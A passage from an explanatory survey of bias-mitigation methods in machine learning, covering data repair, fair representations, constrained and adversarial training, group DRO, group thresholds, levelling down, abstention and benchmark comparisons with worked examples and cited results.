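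The method repairs each input separately, so the repaired inputs can still carry information about the group when combined. This happens if, for example, grades and test scores rise together in one group but are unrelated in the other. The method also works only on inputs that have an order. Feldman and colleagues dropped unordered categories from their experiments, but many of the proxies that worry people most, such as postcodes and colleges, are unordered.

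The system also has to know each new applicant's group, since the repaired value depends on it. A value of 500 becomes 625 for a man and 437.5 for a woman. Using the applicant's group this way may count as disparate treatment. Feldman and colleagues cite *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which the US Supreme Court found disparate treatment after an employer discarded the results of a promotion test because of their racial impact. However, the ranking doesn't have to use the protected attribute directly. Texas ranked students within their own high school, which is correlated with race, when it admitted the top 10% of every class to the University of Texas.

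Developers can repair for several attributes at once by ranking people within each combination, such as non-white women. On the census data, repairing for sex and race together reduced performance about as much as whichever separate repair reduced it more. This probably depended on the dataset being large enough to include enough people in every combination. Alvarez and colleagues warn that uncoordinated use of fairness methods can leave some protected groups worse off, so there is reason to repair for the attributes together where the data allow it.

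### Fair representations

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, try to remove group membership from all the inputs together. They describe each person by their similarity to a small set of prototypes, artificial profiles that the algorithm learns. The probability that a person with inputs x belongs to prototype k is

P(k | x) = exp(−d(x, vk)) / Σj exp(−d(x, vj))

where vk is the prototype's profile and d measures distance, so nearby prototypes get higher probabilities. Training adjusts the prototypes to minimise

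L = Az × Lz + Ax × Lx + Ay × Ly

For each prototype, the algorithm takes the difference between the two groups' average probabilities of belonging to it, and Lz is the sum of these differences. Lx measures how poorly the prototypes reproduce the original inputs, and Ly measures how poorly they predict the label. The developer sets the multipliers Az, Ax and Ay to weight these three terms.

Parity among the prototypes makes the groups' average scores equal because a person's score is an average of the prototypes' scores, weighted by the probabilities above. Suppose there are two prototypes, with scores of 0.8 and 0.2. If both groups belong on average 40% to the first and 60% to the second, both have an average score of 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. But equal average scores don't ensure equal selection rates. Everyone in A could score 0.44 while half of B scores 0.60 and the other half 0.28.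 A threshold of 0.5 would then select nobody from A and half of B.

Zemel and colleagues intended an impartial body to build the representation and give companies only the converted data, which the companies could use for their own predictions. The body would need to know each person's group, because the method measures distance differently for each group to allow for differences in what an input means. For example, good grades in economics might predict success at university in one community, while excellence in sport might predict it in another.

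The method optimizes for parity only on the training data, and it trades parity off against two other goals. A company that receives the representation therefore still has to check its own decisions for parity.

### Constraints and penalties

Data methods correct what the model learns from but do not check what it then decides. Developers can instead build the fairness measure into the training objective. Agarwal and colleagues write the task as

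minimise error(Q) subject to |sg(Q) − s(Q)| ≤ ε for every group g

where Q is the classifier, sg its selection rate for group g, s its overall selection rate, and ε the largest difference the developer will accept. This version is for demographic parity. For equalised odds, the same limits apply separately to qualified and to unqualified people.

The method then turns the limits into penalties:

L(Q, λ) = error(Q) + Σk λk × (vk(Q) − ε)

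Here vk is the difference that constraint k limits and λk is the penalty on it. (Each absolute value becomes two constraints, one for each direction.) Training works like a game in which a learner chooses Q to make L small and an opponent chooses the penalties to make L large:

1. All the penalties start equal.
2. The learner trains a classifier that minimises L under the current penalties.
3. The opponent measures the classifier's differences on the training data. It raises the penalties on the constraints that the classifier violates most and lowers those on constraints it meets easily, keeping the total below a fixed bound.
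4. The procedure averages all the classifiers and penalties so far. If neither side could gain more than a small amount by changing its choice, it stops. Otherwise it returns to step 2.

An ordinary learning algorithm can carry out step 2, because the penalties can be expressed as losses on individual decisions. Suppose that a wrong decision has a loss of 1, and that the penalties add 0.2 to the loss for selecting anyone from A and subtract 0.2 for selecting anyone from B. The policy with the lowest expected loss then selects people from A whose chance of being qualified is above 60% and people from B whose chance is above 40%. If the protected attribute is not an input, the learner can only approximate this policy, using inputs that are correlated with the attribute.

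The result is a randomised classifier, a collection of classifiers from which the system draws one for each decision. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) argues that this may be impractical for loans, since a rejected applicant could apply again and get a different answer. Agarwal and colleagues also offer a grid search, which tries a range of fixed penalties and keeps a single classifier. This is easy with two groups. With four, the search has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalised odds, which they consider too computationally demanding.

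Developers can misread the limit ε as the largest gap allowed between two groups. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a standard format for documenting mitigation methods, notes that this gap may be twice as large as ε, because the constraint compares each group with the overall rate. If the overall selection rate is 44% and ε is 2 percentage points, one group can be at 46% and the other at 42%.

The method requires the protected attribute for every training case but not for new applicants. Agarwal and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the classifier's error on new cases is close to the lowest that the constraints allow and its differences between groups are close to the chosen limits. For most types of model, the margin on each group's difference shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so it is about ten times as wide for a group of 100 as for a group of 10,000. The proof assumes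 that new cases come from the same population as the training data and that the learner finds the best possible classifier in every round.

This method cannot enforce predictive parity, because its constraints can only compare people on facts that are fixed before the classifier decides, such as their group and label, whereas predictive parity concerns the people the classifier selects.

Later work addresses some of these limits. *FIFA* (2022) modifies the training loss so that fairness on the training data carries over better to new data when some groups or labels are rare, and developers can combine it with either version of the reductions method. The original method handles only yes-or-no decisions, and developers typically use it with one fairness definition at a time. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends it to tasks with more than two outcomes,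 such as sorting applicants into interview, reserve and reject.

### Training against an adversary

*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) uses a second model instead of a list of constraints. A predictor estimates the label, and an adversary predicts the protected attribute from the predictor's output. If the output doesn't help even the best possible adversary, it contains no information about the group, and the predictor satisfies demographic parity. For equalised odds, the adversary also receives the true label, so the output helps it only if it adds information about the group beyond what the label provides. For equal opportunity, the adversary is trained only on qualified people.

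Both models learn by gradient descent. A model's loss is a number that measures how wrong its outputs are, and the gradient shows how the loss would change with each of the model's internal numbers, its parameters. At each step the adversary changes its parameters to reduce its own loss. The predictor takes a small step against the direction

gP − proj(gP, gA) − α × gA

where gP and gA are the gradients of the predictor's and the adversary's loss with respect to the predictor's parameters. The first term makes the predictions more accurate. The second removes the part of that change that lies along the adversary's gradient, so that the predictor does not help the adversary by accident. The third makes the adversary's task harder, and α sets how strongly.

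In a small artificial example from Zhang and colleagues, the outcome depends partly on a protected attribute r, and another input, u, is correlated with r. Ordinary training produced a score based on 0.7u + 0.7r. Deleting r would not have achieved demographic parity, because of its correlation with u. Adversarial training for demographic parity produced 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6, in which the negative weight on r cancels the effect of that correlation. The model achieves equal outcomes by using the protected attribute explicitly, which could itself be a legal problem.

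On the US census data, Zhang and colleagues aimed for equalised odds between men and women. The results on the test set were:

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| Share of high earners missed | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the remaining differences between men and women were not statistically significant. But the model barely improved at identifying high-earning women. The rates became equal mainly because it missed more high-earning men, 1,416 instead of 1,194. Selection rates also remained far apart. The published counts give an impact ratio of 0.54 after the correction, up from 0.32.

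Adversarial debiasing works with any predictor trained by gradient descent, and with continuous attributes such as age. It needs the protected attribute during training, and the predictor usually takes it as an input too, though it doesn't have to. Its guarantee is weaker than that of the reductions method. Zhang and colleagues proved that the predictor satisfies the chosen criterion if even the best possible adversary gains nothing from the predictor's output. Their proof that training ends at such a point requires both models to converge, and it relies on assumptions about the loss that they acknowledge most neural networks do not meet. If the adversary can detect only linear relationships, its failure shows only that no linear relationship remains.

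Training also had trouble converging in practice. At first, models trained for equalised odds often ended up closer to demographic parity. Zhang and colleagues had to increase α gradually while shrinking the predictor's steps, and they describe the training as "hard to get right and often touchy". A developer therefore can't assume that the finished model meets the criterion, and has to test the model on data not used in training.

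The adversary can also take an intermediate representation as input instead of the final output. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) used this approach to prepare data for third parties whose aims are unknown, much as Zemel and colleagues had proposed. They matched different adversarial objectives to demographic parity, equalised odds and equal opportunity, and found that the choice of objective was crucial to the fairness of later predictions.

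### Training for the worst-off group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, doesn't try to make groups equal. It tries to make the model as good as possible for the group on which it does worst:

minimise over θ: maxg (average loss in group g)

where θ stands for the model's parameters. Take the earlier model with error rates of 3% for the majority and 43% for the other 5% of applicants. Group DRO rates it by the 43%, not by its average error of 5%. It would prefer a model with error rates of 8% and 15%, even though the average error rises to about 8.4%.

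Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave an efficient way to train such models. Each group has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. It takes a training case and calculates the model's loss on it.
2. It multiplies the weight of that case's group by exp(η × loss), where η is a small constant, and rescales all the weights. Groups with high losses thus gain weight.
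3. It updates the model on that case, with a step proportional to the group's new weight.

Reweighing sets its weights once, based on the sizes of the groups, whereas group DRO adjusts its weights during training based on the model's errors. On MultiNLI, a dataset on which models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, group DRO reached 77.7% accuracy in the group where the model did worst. Ordinary training reached 66.4% on the same measure, and giving the small groups fixed extra weight reached 64.8%.

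The method can fail completely when a neural network is large enough to fit its training data perfectly. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, so there is no worst group left to improve, even if the model does badly on new cases from a small group. Fixed weights have little effect for the same reason. Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated the method's failure on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with models that predict whether someone is blond. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. The table gives test accuracy for the worst group.

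| How training was limited | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, perfect fit to the training data | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Stopping early | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Average accuracy stayed between 91.8% and 95.8% in all six cases, so it would not have revealed the problem. Once the limits prevented a perfect fit, ordinary training kept average accuracy high by making more errors on the small group, while group DRO did not make this tradeoff. The right limit depends on the task, since stopping early helped on MultiNLI but the strong penalty did not.

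Small groups also tend to lose more accuracy between training and testing. On a set of bird photographs whose smallest group had 56 training images, accuracy fell by 15.4 percentage points for that group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's training loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant that the developer chooses, to give small groups more weight in training. This raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy by about 3 points. When C was too large, results improved for the smaller groups but worsened for the larger ones.

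Group DRO needs a group label for every training case, but not for new cases. Sagawa and colleagues' proof that the algorithm approaches the lowest possible worst-group loss covers only convex losses, which have no low points where training can get stuck short of the best solution. The losses of neural networks are generally not convex. Biased labels are also a problem. If a group's labels are inconsistent, its loss stays high whatever the model predicts, and training may concentrate on errors that it cannot fix.

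The worst-group objective offers some protection against one kind of distribution shift, a change in the mix of groups, because the average error cannot exceed the error in the worst group. If the minority in the example grew from 5% to 30% of applicants, the first model's error would rise from 5% to 15%, while the second model's would rise only from about 8.4% to 10.1%. This holds only while the model's error within each group stays the same, and that error may change if a company starts recruiting in a new region or changes what the job involves.

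## Reducing bias by adjusting decisions after training

An organisation that bought its model from a vendor usually cannot retrain it, but can still change how the model's scores are turned into decisions. Post-processing methods do this, most often by setting a separate score threshold for each group.

### A separate threshold for each group

In the shared example, the model selects 500 of 1,000 applicants from A and 380 of 1,000 from B. Suppose the company lowers the threshold for B alone, so that the model selects 270 of B's 300 qualified applicants and 210 of its 700 unqualified ones.

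| | A | B, old threshold | B, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 38% | 48% |
| Impact ratio | | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Qualified among selected | 80% | 63% | 56% |

The model now passes the four-fifths rule comfortably. But it no longer satisfies equalised odds, and it is further from predictive parity, because only 30 of the 100 additional people are qualified. Nobody in A loses an interview, but the company has to interview 980 people instead of 880. If it could interview only 880, it would also have to raise A's threshold.

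Other methods change only the decisions closest to the cut-off. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) describes these "reject option" methods, which define a band of scores where the model is least certain, for example from 0.4 to 0.6. In a common version, people within the band get the favourable decision if they belong to the disadvantaged group and the unfavourable one if they belong to the advantaged group.

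The developer has to specify which group is disadvantaged, and can get this wrong. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, tested six post-processing methods on a model that predicts whether students at an Ontario college will finish their programmes. They built the model from 168,550 student records to stand in for a vendor's system. Their version of the reject option treated the smallest group as disadvantaged, which meant international students. The model already predicted success for 91.6% of international students and 75.6% of domestic ones, and the correction widened this gap to 92.1% against 71.3%. When the researchers identified the disadvantaged group from the measured gap instead, the same method narrowed it. (It is debatable whether a prediction of success is even an advantage here, since advisers contact only the students whom the model expects to fail.)

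### Equalising error rates

Hardt and colleagues showed how to adjust a finished model so that it satisfies equalised odds with the lowest expected loss. Their method uses each group's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold on the model's score varies. With a very high threshold the model selects nobody, so both rates are 0. As the threshold falls, both rates rise until the model selects everyone and both are 1. Selecting people at random would give a diagonal line, and the better the score separates qualified from unqualified people, the further the curve rises above that line.

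By choosing at random between thresholds, a company can also reach any point between the curve and the diagonal. The method therefore works as follows:

1. Draw each group's curve from past cases with known outcomes.
2. Find the area that lies under every group's curve and above the diagonal. These are the combinations of rates that all the groups can share.
3. Pick the point in this area with the lowest expected cost, given how much each kind of error costs.
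4. For each group, find one threshold or a pair of thresholds that produces these rates. With a pair, the system accepts everyone above the higher threshold, rejects everyone below the lower one, and draws lots for those in between.

Equal opportunity is easier to achieve because only the true positive rates have to match. Each group can stay on its own ROC curve with a single fixed threshold, so no decisions have to be randomized.

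The method also works on a model that outputs only yes or no. Suppose a different model has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 for A, but 0.7 and 0.3 for B. No adjustment of these outputs can give B the same rates as A. If both kinds of error cost the same, the best rates that the groups can share are B's own. To bring A to that point, the system keeps the model's decision on each applicant from A with probability 2/3, accepts the applicant regardless with probability 1/6, and rejects the applicant regardless with probability 1/6:

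true positive rate = 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/6 = 0.7

false positive rate = 2/3 × 0.2 + 1/6 = 0.3

Group A has 500 qualified and 500 unqualified applicants. The model used to select 400 of the qualified applicants and 100 of the unqualified ones, and it now selects 350 and 150 on average. Nothing changes for B. Predictive parity still fails, because 70% of those selected from A are qualified, compared with 50% of those selected from B. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) argues that this remaining conflict can disappear if the decision-maker also changes the stakes of the decision, because people adapt their behaviour to them.

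Hardt and colleagues tried the method on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, comparing Asian, Black, Hispanic and White borrowers. They assumed that a lender profits from loans to people with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. The table gives the lender's profit as a share of what it could earn with the most profitable threshold for each group.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
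| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Among people who would not have defaulted, Black people were much less likely to qualify for a loan than White or Asian people when everyone faced the same threshold. Both equal opportunity and equalised odds remove this gap. Equalised odds costs the lender more because the lender cannot take advantage of the score's greater accuracy for White borrowers. Non-defaulters in every group were also slightly less likely to qualify under equalised odds than under equal opportunity.

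Hardt and colleagues proved that if the original score is close to the best possible predictor, the adjusted decisions are close to the best that satisfy the criterion. The guarantee is weaker when the score is poor. In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017), Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues showed that correcting a predictor after training "can be highly suboptimal", but also argued that finding the best fair predictor directly is computationally intractable. The approach has done well in practice, and the large comparison in the next section favours it. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) develops the approach further by searching over the rates each group can achieve instead of over thresholds.

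### Levelling down

In the yes-or-no example, the groups become equal only because the model gets worse for A. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) object to such "levelling down". They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among White ones. A hospital could first relabel the least certain "low risk" Black patients as "high risk", which would catch more cancers but also lead to more unnecessary scans. At some point the extra errors would become unacceptable, perhaps before the gap had closed. If so, the hospital could close the rest of the gap only by relabelling some White patients as "low risk", which would leave more of their cancers undetected and help no Black patient.

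Levelling down happens because most group criteria require equal rates without specifying the level. Demographic parity, for example, holds whether the model selects 10% of each group or 90%. Developers usually choose the most accurate model that meets the criterion, and accuracy falls least when they change the decisions in uncertain cases in both groups, which raises one group's rate and lowers the other's. Mittelstadt and colleagues found the same pattern in two methods from the previous section, the reductions method on the Adult dataset and reweighing on German credit data. A report that gives only the gap between groups would not reveal levelling down.

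McConvey and colleagues' experiment shows that a badly chosen level can do a lot of damage. One of their methods set thresholds so that the model predicted success for half of each group. This nearly closed the gap between women and men, but among students who did finish, the share predicted to finish fell from 97% to 59% for women and from 93% to 64% for men. The new thresholds also caught many more struggling students, but only by flagging about half of all students, while the college's advisers could handle perhaps 8% to 25%.

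Hardt and colleagues defend their approach mainly because it gives companies an incentive to collect better data. Without a fairness requirement, prediction errors harm qualified people in a small, poorly predicted group, whereas equalised odds shifts much of that harm to the company. They also advise using the adjustment only when better data and inputs are no longer an option. This defence is reasonable for a company that builds its own model. It is much weaker for a college that buys one, because the errors harm the college but only the vendor can fix them. Even when a company builds its own model, some of the harm falls on the qualified applicants whom the lottery rejects until the model improves.

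Another defence is that some goods are scarce, so one group can gain only if another gives something up. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this defence for jobs and university places where one group has an entrenched advantage. The defence would justify raising A's threshold if the company had only 880 interviews to offer. But it does not justify the lottery in the yes-or-no example, because the 50 places that qualified applicants from A lose go to unqualified applicants from A.

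*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) defends group measures on different grounds. Because no system distributes benefits perfectly, comparing groups helps show whether the failures fall systematically on one of them. Mittelstadt and colleagues also consider the measures useful for diagnosis, but they object to using equality as the target when choosing a model.

They propose setting a minimum for each group instead, such as a lowest acceptable selection rate or true positive rate, and using group thresholds to reach it. Lowering the rate of a group that is doing well then does not help meet the requirement. On the Adult dataset, this raised women's selection rate to match men's without changing men's, though it reduced overall accuracy more than ordinary demographic parity did.

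Levelling up can mean accepting many more unqualified people. In the yes-or-no example, the company could raise B's true positive rate to 0.8 by accepting a random third of the people in B whom the model rejects. That would add 30 qualified people and about 163 unqualified ones. Lowering a threshold would usually add fewer unqualified people, but it requires scores. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests keeping equality as a goal while guaranteeing each group a baseline, which makes levelling down impossible. If A's baseline were its current rates, no adjustment in this example could achieve equalised odds, and the company would need a better model.

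### Sending uncertain cases to a person

A system can also decline to decide uncertain cases and pass them to a person, which is called abstention or selective classification. This usually makes the model more accurate on the cases it keeps, but the improvement can mainly benefit groups for which it already worked well. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this on five datasets. On MultiNLI, abstaining on half the cases raised accuracy from 77% to 95% in the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% in the worst. On the CelebA photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model abstained more.

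Abstention fails when a model is confidently wrong. Jones and colleagues describe models that detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead. It may then miss patients who have fluid but no tube, who are the most likely to be undiagnosed. If it is confident that they have no fluid, it will not refer them to a doctor. Models trained with group DRO had similar accuracy across groups before abstaining, and abstaining made them more accurate for every group.

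A group with little training data can have the opposite problem, because the model is uncertain about many of its members and refers them to a human more often. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) point out that one borrower could then get a consistent score while another with similar finances is left to a loan officer's discretion. They would rather show the officer every prediction and add a warning to the uncertain ones, which they argue is easier to justify under UK law. It is unclear whether this improves decisions, because an officer who sees a warning might reject someone the model would have accepted. Sargeant and colleagues cite evidence that most human overrides are no better than chance or favour already advantaged groups.

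*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that also abstains when a prediction looks unfair. The system first searches for subgroups that get worse predictions than other people with the same relevant characteristics, such as Black people with a master's degree. If someone belongs to such a subgroup, it compares their prediction with the outcomes of the most similar people inside and outside a favoured reference group. It sends confident but apparently unfair predictions to a reviewer with the reasons attached, and reverses those that look both unfair and uncertain. Lenders and colleagues report smaller gaps between groups among the cases the system decides itself, but the overall effect also depends on how reviewers decide the rest.

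### Knowing the group and refitting the thresholds

Unlike the reductions method, group thresholds require each applicant's group at the time of decision. People may decline to give this information, and some groups are too small for a reliable threshold. McConvey and colleagues' test data included only 42 students in a gender category that combined non-binary students with those whose gender was missing. *CAFP* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need the applicant's group at the time of decision. It queries the model twice for each person and averages counterfactual predictions, but changing only the protected attribute in these queries would leave the effect of proxies in place.

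Adjusting decisions by group may also be unlawful, since two people with the same score can get different decisions because of their race or sex. Sargeant and colleagues explain that UK law allows almost no justification for treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute, even when the motive is good. McConvey and colleagues report that Canadian human rights frameworks are more permissive about using demographic data to promote equity.

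Thresholds may need refitting when the population changes. If the company advertises in a new region and qualified applicants from there tend to score lower, the old threshold for B will produce a lower true positive rate. A change in B's base rate would also alter its selection rate. Refitting is quick because it requires only counts of people by score, group and outcome, but the company first needs outcomes for the new applicants. If the outcome is a performance rating after two years in the job, the company will have to wait at least two years, and will then have ratings only for the people it hired.

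## How the methods compare on benchmark datasets

Papers that propose a mitigation method usually report that it beats earlier ones, but the comparison is often uneven. The new method may start from a more accurate model than the others, or it may lose less accuracy because it leaves a larger gap between groups. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) accounted for both problems when they compared group thresholds with five methods that act before or during training.

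### Group thresholds against other methods

Cruz and Hardt measured the equalised odds gap, which is the larger of the differences between groups in true positive rate and in false positive rate. To compare a fairness-trained model with an ordinary one, they first "unprocessed" the fairness-trained model by resetting its group thresholds to maximise accuracy alone, which shows how good its underlying scores are. They could then set new thresholds on the best scores to allow any gap they chose, and compare the result with other models that had the same gap.

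The study used five prediction tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey, a large US census survey, including predicting people's income and whether they had a job. Each task had between 0.6 and 2.3 million records, and the protected attribute was race, in four groups. For each task, the researchers trained 1,000 models, 50 for each of 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method. They also used a dataset on health-care use and repeated the census tasks with only Black and White people, for a total of 11,000 models in 11 scenarios.

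In every scenario, the most accurate model with group thresholds matched or beat all the other models at every allowed gap. Among the other methods, the reductions method and a fairness-constrained form of gradient boosting (which combines many small decision trees) did best. Learned fair representations could achieve small gaps, but with a large loss of accuracy.

On three of the five census tasks, though, a model trained with a fairness method produced the most accurate scores. Extra computation may be one reason, since the reductions method took about ten times as long as ordinary training. A developer who has the computing power may therefore do best to try several training methods, pick the model with the most accurate scores and set a separate threshold on those scores for each group.

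The comparison covers only equalised odds and leaves out reweighing, adversarial training and group DRO. The training and test data came from the same year's survey, so the result does not show that the thresholds would still work a few years later.

### Rankings on more datasets

In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) found that no method was consistently best. They combined the 44 datasets in their FairGround collection with different protected attributes to make 136 scenarios. In each scenario, they ran seven mitigation methods and an unmitigated model five times each, producing 5,440 models in total. Each of the five runs used a different training-test split and a different random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training.

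Fair representations, grid search and adversarial training tended to rank well on fairness and performance, but their rankings varied considerably between scenarios. Fair representations sometimes failed to produce a usable model, and adversarial training often improved fairness but sharply reduced performance. In many cases a method changed a measure by 0.01 or less. The results of all seven methods depended on how well the other inputs predicted the protected attribute, while differences in base rates were critical for some methods and negligible for others.

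These findings do not directly contradict Cruz and Hardt's. Simson and colleagues mostly used logistic regression, a simpler model than gradient boosting, and some of their datasets were very small, the smallest having 118 records. They also describe their post-processing method as group thresholds, but the method listed in their results instead gives some randomly chosen people their group's average score.

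The rankings pool results across datasets, splits and seeds, so they do not show how much of the variation comes from chance. Ferrara's repeated splits of the COMPAS data showed that chance can cause much of the variation when groups are small.

Small samples are also a problem in health data. Criscuolo, Salnitri and Martinenghi (2026), in *FAIR-CARE*, tested 12 methods on seven health datasets with six types of model, 11 fairness measures and four performance measures. They count 69,696 configurations, but most of these are different measurements of the same models, which cover at most 792 combinations of method, model type, dataset and protected attribute. One dataset describes 878 sepsis patients, of whom about 35 died. The researchers divided small datasets into five parts for testing, so each part had about seven deaths, too few to reliably compare true positive rates between men and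 women.

Criscuolo and colleagues found that mitigation often reduced performance, but the trade-off was "neither universal nor linear", and some methods improved fairness with minimal loss of accuracy. They defined fairness fairly leniently, accepting differences of up to 15 percentage points or, on their ratio scale, an impact ratio above about 0.74. The hiring model in the shared example would pass both tests, although it fails the four-fifths rule.

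### What the popular datasets record

Three datasets dominate fairness research, and all have serious flaws. One of them, Adult, has been public since 1996 and holds census records on about 49,000 people. Its task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, which few organisations need to do. Simson and colleagues list contrived tasks among the known problems of popular benchmarks.

The COMPAS dataset contains Florida defendants' criminal histories, risk scores and any reoffending within two years. Cruz and Hardt declined to use it because other researchers had found measurement bias and label leakage (some inputs reveal the outcome). They also left out German Credit, which has only 1,000 records, dates from 1973 to 1975 and encodes sex in a way that can't be recovered.

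*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) introduced the census tasks that Cruz and Hardt used. Its income task is a modern version of Adult with 1.6 million records, enough to study several racial groups at once. Equality is harder to achieve across more groups. In Cruz and Hardt's experiments, the most accurate model on this task had an equalised odds gap of 38 percentage points across four racial groups, compared with 16 when the data covered only Black and White people.

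Simson and colleagues say researchers often choose datasets for convenience or popularity, which partly explains why the older ones remain common. The fairness toolkits listed in their paper each include 6 to 11 datasets. Choosing datasets this way can distort conclusions about methods. Each of the seven methods in FairGround achieved the smallest equalised odds gap in at least one scenario, but on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, three of them never came first on either equalised odds or demographic parity. A researcher who used only those datasets might wrongly dismiss those three methods.

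FairGround is less varied than its size suggests. Its 44 datasets include four versions of German Credit, three of COMPAS and ten drawn from the newer census tasks. Nearly 60% of the datasets come from the United States.

### When the test labels are biased

A larger or newer dataset doesn't help if its labels are biased. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 400 are qualified, but prejudiced raters recorded 100 of the qualified people in B as unqualified. One model selects exactly the qualified applicants, and another selects exactly those the raters recorded as qualified.

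| | Accuracy on recorded labels | Equalised odds gap on recorded labels | Accuracy on true labels | Equalised odds gap on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selects the truly qualified | 95% | 14 points | 100% | 0 |
| Copies the raters | 100% | 0 | 95% | 25 points |

When scored on the recorded labels, the prejudiced model looks both more accurate and fairer than the other model. Demographic parity, which doesn't use labels, would rank the two correctly, because the prejudiced model selects 40% of group A and 30% of group B, while the other selects 40% of each.

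*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) formalizes this situation by assuming that correct labels exist but are unknown, and that the recorded labels came from someone who was biased but meant to be accurate. Testing a mitigation method properly then requires both the correct and the recorded labels, which very few datasets have.

Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, created such datasets from student records in which men and women had similar results. They treated the original labels as correct and added bias in controlled amounts. For label bias, they changed each score to

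biased score = original score − β × scale + random noise

for members of the disadvantaged group, where β sets the strength of the bias and the scale is half the range of scores. (Everyone else's score changed only by the noise.) If grades run from 0 to 20 and the pass mark is 10, a β of 0.3 takes 3 points off. A boy with 12 points would then have 9, apart from the noise, and the data would record him as failing.

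They also created three kinds of selection bias. Removing members of the disadvantaged group at random had a negligible effect on the models, so the researchers left it out of their comparison of mitigation methods. In self-selection, weaker members of the disadvantaged group were more likely to be missing, as when women apply for a job only if they are highly qualified. In malicious selection, the data lacked some successful members of the disadvantaged group and some unsuccessful members of the other group. Legast and colleagues then trained models on the biased data, applied eight mitigation methods and scored the results on both the biased and the original data. The table shows how five of the methods did on the original data.

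| Method | After label bias | After self-selection or malicious selection |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Helped | Came close to the unbiased model |
| Relabelling | Helped | Added substantial unfairness |
| Deleting the protected attribute | Helped | Came close to the unbiased model |
| Equalised odds adjustment | Little benefit or harm | Little benefit or harm |
| Reject option for demographic parity | Came close to the unbiased model | Added substantial unfairness |

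The best method depended on how the data had become biased. Relabelling and the reject option both change outcomes in favour of the disadvantaged group. This reverses label bias, but it overcorrects when the labels are right and the bias comes from who is missing from the data. On one course's data with label bias, two versions of the reject option performed best when tested against the original labels but appeared to perform poorly when tested against the biased ones.

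Two of the results need qualifying. Deleting the protected attribute worked well because sex had almost no relationship with the original outcomes. On Adult, where sex can be inferred from other inputs, Kamiran and Calders found that deletion achieved nothing. The equalised odds adjustment used only yes-or-no predictions, whereas Cruz and Hardt set thresholds on scores, so its poor result is weak evidence against their method. The adjustment also took its targets from biased labels. Label bias is less of a concern when the label is a census answer about employment than when it is a manager's rating.

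### Why the trade-off disappeared

In most comparisons, methods that improve fairness reduce accuracy. But when Legast and colleagues scored models on the original labels instead of the biased ones, several methods improved both. As in the two-model example, this happens because a corrected prejudiced decision disagrees with the biased label, so it counts as an error on the biased labels but as correct on the original ones.

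The result depends on the assumption that the groups have nearly equal base rates once the bias is removed. Equal selection rates are then compatible with perfect accuracy, and demographic parity no longer conflicts with equalised odds. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019), a theoretical analysis of how fairness constraints can improve accuracy when training data are biased, also assumes equal base rates. If the true base rates are 50% and 30%, as in the original shared example, demographic parity still requires some wrong decisions.

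The experiment shows that a measured trade-off can be an artefact of biased labels, but not that every trade-off is. To tell whether a trade-off in its data is an artefact, a company needs evidence about the true base rates, which its records may not provide.

### A hiring experiment with comparable applicants

Researchers can get such evidence by creating the applicants. Sariola, Button and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Fairness*, used data from an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 40,208 fictitious résumés to 13,371 job openings in retail sales, administration, cleaning and security in 11 US cities. The applicants were about 30, 50 or 65 years old, and the researchers gave them comparable skills and experience. Employers called back 19% of the youngest group and 14% of the two older groups combined. Because the résumés were comparable, this difference is an estimate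 of the employers' age bias.

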